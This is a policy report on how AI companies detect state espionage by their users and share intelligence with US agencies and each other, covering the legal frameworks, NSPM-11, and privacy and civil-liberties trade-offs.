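Investigators have to read users' conversations, and most of the people a filter flags will be innocent. In the invented example, staff would investigate about 10,000 innocent customers to find 90 spies. Anthropic's September report gives no figures for how many users' conversations its staff read, or how many of those users were innocent.

A search for state-linked accounts can also take in civilian researchers. In one search described in the report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. The researchers were not allowed to use Claude from their locations, but breaking a company's regional rules is a small offence compared with making weapons, and Anthropic's staff learned what they were all working on.

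Anthropic sees a benefit in this, writing that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets of defensive value and that AI companies have a view of real-world threats that even governments lack. That is true, but it also means that a private company is gathering foreign scientists' secrets through a commercial product. The customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek whose requests ended up on Anthropic's servers hadn't chosen to use Claude.

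AI companies also have to decide how long to keep conversations. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't retain their data. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state researchers evade its controls, and argues that it needs to retain some data to spot misuse. But a hospital or law firm may need such an agreement to protect its patients or clients. Keeping conversations longer also gives hackers more to steal and staff more to look up. Employees who review conversations have much the same kind of access that Saudi Arabia paid for at Twitter, so expanding this work to catch spies also creates more jobs that would be useful to a spy.

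### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is separate from the six-week delay in training its next model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he wrote that holding back models had led to "costly delays".

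In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including what safeguards they build and whether they will hold a model back. A spy can do more harm with a stronger model, so a company releasing one wants to catch a larger share of spies. If it does this by flagging more people with the same filter, it also blocks more honest customers, including those who defend computer networks. The company needs a better filter to catch more spies without blocking more honest customers, which helps explain why it might delay a release.

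The pause wouldn't have prevented the espionage Anthropic has documented. Those hackers and surveillance offices used models that were already on sale, which the pause doesn't withdraw. Zhipu's retreat to Opus 4.6 suggests that people who find the newest model too well protected will try an older one. While it lasts, the pause does keep them from using a more capable model, unless someone steals it.

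Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It also notes that the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the products earning money this quarter had already shipped. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, though the commentary concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

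Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who could check whether the company really is holding models back. They would still need a standard to judge the filters against. Before general releases resume, Anthropic could supply one by publishing the share of misuse that its filters must catch and the share of innocent requests they may block.

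## How AI companies and governments share intelligence

In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The company told its employees and board that April but didn't tell the FBI or the public. The breach became public when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI went to the FBI after staff found the recorder in a conference room, and agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan nine days after the discovery.

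In 2023, OpenAI kept quiet about a hacker who had reached a forum where staff discussed upcoming technology. Executives saw no need to tell anyone outside the company because the hacker hadn't reached the systems that held its code and users' data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. They also believed that the hacker had no link to a foreign government and didn't consider the breach a threat to national security. OpenAI told Business Insider that it had fixed the underlying weakness.

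The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 took no customer data, so customers didn't need a warning, but engineers' discussions of unreleased technology are also worth stealing. OpenAI did not tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual, which the FBI was better placed to check. Fortune (2024) reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 and denied that the memo was the reason.

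Nobody has shown that OpenAI was wrong about the hacker. It also had less choice about going to the authorities in 2026, because it suspected one of its employees of a crime and only they could search his home and computer.

### What passes in each direction

A developer that catches a spy among its customers can warn the victims, tell other developers, tell the government or publish what it found. Anthropic did all four with GTG-1002, though it kept the technical traces out of its public report. Apart from specific spying cases, companies also give the government unreleased models to test and tell it about software flaws that their models have found.

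Governments could offer a lot in return. An intelligence service may have intercepted messages that show whom a hacker works for, or know which servers a foreign agency will use next. But almost all the public evidence of government help consists of advisories that anyone can read. A private warning to a company's security team would leave no public trace, so companies may be getting more help than outsiders can see.

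| Channel | What passes through it | Public results |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Reports of crimes, warnings about hostile groups | Arrests of Linwei Ding and Alfozan |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Warnings about foreign threats, models for testing | September 2026 advisory on distillation, with the FBI and CISA |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Traces of attacks, software flaws | The same advisory, and a part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse |
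| Frontier Model Forum | Information among leading developers | Some coordination, few published details |
| Direct tips between companies | Accounts, servers, descriptions of behaviour | Bans of five hacking groups in 2024, and later cases |
| AI information-sharing centre | Nothing yet | Experts have proposed one |

### The FBI, the NSA and CISA

Companies go to the FBI when they suspect a crime, as Google did over Ding. The bureau can also share what it learns from one victim with others. It praised private companies' cooperation against Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into American telephone networks. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits that cooperation with containing the hackers in the United States and getting information to 80 other countries. The law firm favours renewing the law that protects such sharing. No publicly known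 AI case has involved cooperation on that scale.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to help defend AI systems. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of copying AI models through distillation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies found that the copying went back to at least late 2024 and covered versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A single developer can see only the copying of its own models, so the government can add a view across developers.

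The advisory also described signs of distillation and recommended that companies immediately look for abnormal accounts and usage, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The drawback of altering answers is that filters make mistakes, and an innocent customer who isn't told that their answers were deliberately worsened can't complain.

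The government had promised this kind of help in April, when the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models. It planned to share intelligence with companies and develop good practice with them, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry China's AI labs. The advisory came four and a half months later, although Anthropic had published its first account of the copying in February. Companies may have received private briefings before the advisory.

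CISA is the civilian agency that warns companies about hacking. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, gave private organisations 12 million unclassified threat indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). The figures don't show how many anyone used.

A newer channel for sharing information about software flaws is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched on 14 July 2026 and run by the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI developers, banks, utilities and others can use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice, and engineers from industry and government decide which ones to fix first. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say which companies were taking part. SC Media expected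 Anthropic to join, because the company had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. At launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run the daily work or how it would protect sensitive data, though any intelligence service would value a secret list of unfixed flaws in banks and power companies.

Government testers also examine the models themselves, which shows what a spy could do with a model but doesn't identify spies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on versions with weakened or missing safeguards. It then signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The NSA has a key role in a separate voluntary programme.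 Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Sharing between companies

Direct tips have the best public record of any channel. Microsoft's tips led to OpenAI's first bans of state hackers, OpenAI later told Anthropic about a banned user, and OpenAI and Anthropic both helped Microsoft investigate the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. Tips are fast and need no new institution, but senders share them only with companies they know and trust, which can leave out small developers.

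The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a more permanent arrangement. Gekker and colleagues credit it with some coordination among leading companies, but find gaps in its membership, in how deeply it covers security and in its day-to-day exchange of information. They add that when one organisation discovers an attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens again.

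Gekker and colleagues suggest an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. The experts they consulted ranked information sharing second in importance among all the priorities considered. Banks, hospitals and energy companies already have ISACs. Members typically pay fees, report incidents under agreed confidentiality rules, and get warnings that leave out the victim's name. An ISAC for AI could also collect near misses, such as a phishing email that an employee almost opened.

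An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) would be particularly useful against proxy networks. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi used some of the same suppliers of fraudulent Claude accounts, and such a supplier can open accounts with several developers at once. If each developer sees 50 suspicious accounts, each may decide they aren't worth much effort. If the developers pooled their data, they might notice that the accounts share payment cards.

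However, a company may not want its rivals to know how it was attacked. Gekker and colleagues list antitrust law, liability and contracts with customers among the legal obstacles to sharing. An ISAC would also hold details of every member's weaknesses, so it would itself need protection against spies.

### What American law lets a company hand over

Two federal laws matter most. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store the public's communications may disclose them voluntarily. They may give the contents to the government only in certain circumstances:

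- The user has consented.
- The company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure can't wait.
- The company needs to disclose the contents to protect its own rights or property.
- The company came across the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime. This exception covers disclosure to law enforcement.

Congress wrote this law long before chatbots existed, so lawyers can argue about whether it covers conversations with them. If it does, its emergency exception might apply to a plan to recruit informants inside an armed group, because people could die, but probably not to a file on a cardinal's political views. A company that deliberately searches for spies would also struggle to claim that it found the evidence inadvertently. Companies can point to terms of service that warn users about disclosure, though it's debatable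 whether accepting those terms amounts to consent.

The act lets a company share account details, such as network addresses, with private parties, including other companies, but the company needs one of the exceptions to volunteer them to a government agency. The government can still demand either kind of information through legal process, such as a warrant.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) removes many of these obstacles to sharing information about hacking. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and the government, even when other laws would forbid it. It protects those who follow its rules from lawsuits, exempts the sharing from antitrust law and keeps the information confidential. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated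 to the threat.

The act covers threats to computer systems and the information on them, and it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. On that wording, it helps with some of the cases that AI companies report much more than with others:

| What a company finds | Does the 2015 act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| Servers and malware of a hacking group | Yes |
| Distillation through stolen keys and payment cards | Probably, because more than a breach of terms is involved |
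| Distillation by a customer who paid honestly but broke the terms | Doubtful |
| A security office's files on dissidents, compiled from public posts | Probably not, since nobody is attacking a computer |
| A covert propaganda campaign | Probably not, for the same reason |

The protection is therefore weakest for surveillance, where victims are least likely to find out for themselves.

The 2015 act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, around the time Anthropic was finishing its GTG-1002 investigation. It lapsed twice, and in February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively until the end of September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that a temporary spending law then extended it into December. The February renewal covered the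 earlier gap, but a lawyer advising a company during that gap couldn't have promised that it would.

Another lapse of the cyber sharing law is quite possible. Congress has tied the law to spending laws, and negotiators had got no closer to a deal on those by 20 November, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber sharing law to 2035, but a July vote to begin debate on the bill in the Senate failed 50 to 46, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants to add free speech protections.

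Companies could still share information after a lapse because no law bans it outright, but their lawyers would have to review each disclosure more carefully. Business groups told House leaders in July that a lapse would put Gold Eagle fundamentally at risk.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, known as NSPM-11. Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies that would help protect the most advanced American AI. The full text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), lists what the partnerships may include:

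- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly hackers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and digital security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to arms manufacturers.

The agencies must develop partnerships, but everything on this list is optional. The section assigns none of the work to the FBI or CISA, though other parts of the government's effort rely on both. It also directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies where practicable.

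Government red teams could be especially valuable because they know methods of attack that few private testers can reproduce. A developer that uses only private testers may never learn how well its defenses would hold up against a state. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach level four of RAND's five-level security scale in two to three years with their own money, but that level five, which protects against the most capable states, would take at least five years and require active government help.

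An ordinary background check mostly covers criminal records and past jobs. Government help with vetting would go well beyond that, because investigators for security clearances also examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel. Repeating such checks after Ding started talking to investors in China might have raised questions about his dealings there.

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum the Biden administration issued in October 2024. NSM-25 told agencies to give AI developers the cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they needed to protect their inventions, and made foreign operations against the American AI sector a top intelligence priority, according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. NSPM-11 has a weaker instruction, which makes threat intelligence one possible element of a partnership. It also orders the intelligence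 agencies to prioritise foreign AI that threatens the United States, a separate issue from foreign spying on American developers. A classified annex may contain more.

The White House gave reasons for the change that were unrelated to espionage. Its *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called NSM-25 outdated and objected that it had imposed ideological requirements and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

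The NSA has taken on its testing role since June, and the distillation advisory fits section 4(c), which mentions distillation by name. But neither the agencies nor the companies appear to have announced the kind of partnership the section describes, with named members and agreed terms. The agencies may have good reasons to keep such agreements secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether they met the October deadline.

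### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The day after that deadline, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he had told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that his announcement gave it no stated authority.

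Trump's AI "Super Intelligence Force" followed an accord that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised internal checks, outside audits and board reviews of how their models behave, and agreed to meet regularly to improve safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears not to be legally binding. In early December the White House said the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee would meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

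The accord mostly concerns what companies' own models might do, so it adds little directly to counterespionage. The regular meetings could become a place to share information about espionage, but the published terms don't require it.

After the force's first meeting in October, Clayton told CNBC that companies and the government both needed to be wary of commercial and state spying, and cited the OpenAI arrest, Frudd reported. The actions he described from the meeting were a plan for carrying out the accord, a study of risks, new committees and regular reports on jobs. They did not include a new way to warn companies about spies. But Clayton already oversees the agencies that hold such warnings, so he could order more sharing without waiting for the force.

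The United States also agreed with China in September to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help if an AI system caused damage across borders and each government suspected the other. It is unlikely to help with espionage, since Beijing denies the operations that companies attribute to China and has no reason to confirm them privately.

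### Voluntary reports and classified warnings

Nearly all the sharing described here is voluntary. The weakness of this arrangement, as the 2023 breach shows, is that the company decides whether a break-in matters to national security, often before it knows who was responsible.

From early 2027, a rule under a 2022 law will probably require companies in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would probably cover the largest AI developers. Whether it would have applied to the 2023 breach depends on whether the theft of engineers' discussions counts as a significant loss of confidentiality. It wouldn't cover a spy who uses a chatbot as a customer, because that doesn't endanger the developer's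 own systems.

Even a willing agency may be unable to tell a company what it knows. Much of what the US government learns about foreign spies is classified, and only people with security clearances may see it. Most staff at an AI developer don't have a clearance, and many normally can't get one because they aren't American citizens. A security chief with a clearance could read a warning that a foreign service is interested in a certain team but be unable to explain it to the team's manager.

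The government has to protect its sources. If the NSA tells a company that ten accounts belong to a Chinese intelligence unit, and the company bans exactly those ten the next day, the unit will wonder how the company identified them. Agencies can remove the details that would reveal a source, but that makes the warning harder to act on.

Companies that sell to the military can avoid part of this problem. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks, and staff who work on those networks normally need clearances. Gekker and colleagues suggest helping AI companies get more clearances, and having the NSA's AI Security Center and CISA give them unclassified descriptions of how states target AI staff. Unclassified descriptions would reach more people, including employees who can't get a clearance.

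### Civil liberties

Privacy advocates worry about what AI companies share with governments. An AI developer's logs contain medical questions, legal problems and political opinions, and sharing arrangements that start with foreign hackers could extend to ordinary users. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, accuses NSPM-11 of paying lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but leaves the government's own lawyers to decide what is lawful.

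Sharing intelligence about foreign propaganda poses a greater risk to free speech than sharing a list of malicious servers, because propaganda investigations involve political opinions that ordinary citizens may also hold. Senator Rand Paul's objection to renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also concerns free speech, though the act covers technical indicators.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

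Anthropic, which publishes the most detailed reports on spies, has had poor relations with the Pentagon for much of 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a California court had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

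Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 orders military and intelligence agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

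Under the memorandum, agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year for reasons such as sharing threat intelligence. The agency's head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The government evidently expected that it might need information from a company it was otherwise refusing to do business with.

The clause applies to contracts, and a company doesn't need a contract to warn an agency about a spy. Anthropic can therefore keep sending warnings whatever happens in court, and after the designation dispute had begun, SC Media still expected the company to join Gold Eagle. But the dispute could affect the intelligence Anthropic receives from the government. Companies usually need a government sponsor to get the clearances that let their staff read classified warnings, and agencies usually sponsor a company because it has a classified contract. A company that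 the military treats as a risk may have more trouble finding a sponsor.

Other government decisions may also make companies cautious. Gold reports that the White House used export controls to stop the release of an Anthropic model, later lifted the ban, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. A developer that expects officials to use its disclosures against its next product has a reason to disclose less. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI held back a warning for this reason, and the NSA's December statement about companies' undisclosed discoveries on encryption suggests that important information still reaches the government.

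### How Britain does it

Section 19 of Britain's Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to help with their work without breaching a duty of confidence, though data protection law still applies. This protection has no expiry date. Unlike the American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, it isn't limited to information about hacking, so a British developer could use it to report a foreign security office's files on dissidents. But it doesn't cover sharing between companies, which the American act also protects.

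British companies also deal with fewer agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises them on hacking, is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises on insiders and the security of buildings, is part of MI5. The National Cyber Security Centre can therefore use GCHQ's secret intelligence in its advice without having to get it from another department. The disadvantage is that companies must seek help from an organisation that also collects intelligence, whereas CISA is a civilian agency.

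Britain's simpler system doesn't give it more intelligence to share, because most of the leading developers are American, as are the teams that investigate misuse of their models. British services depend on what those companies choose to tell them and on what the US government passes on.
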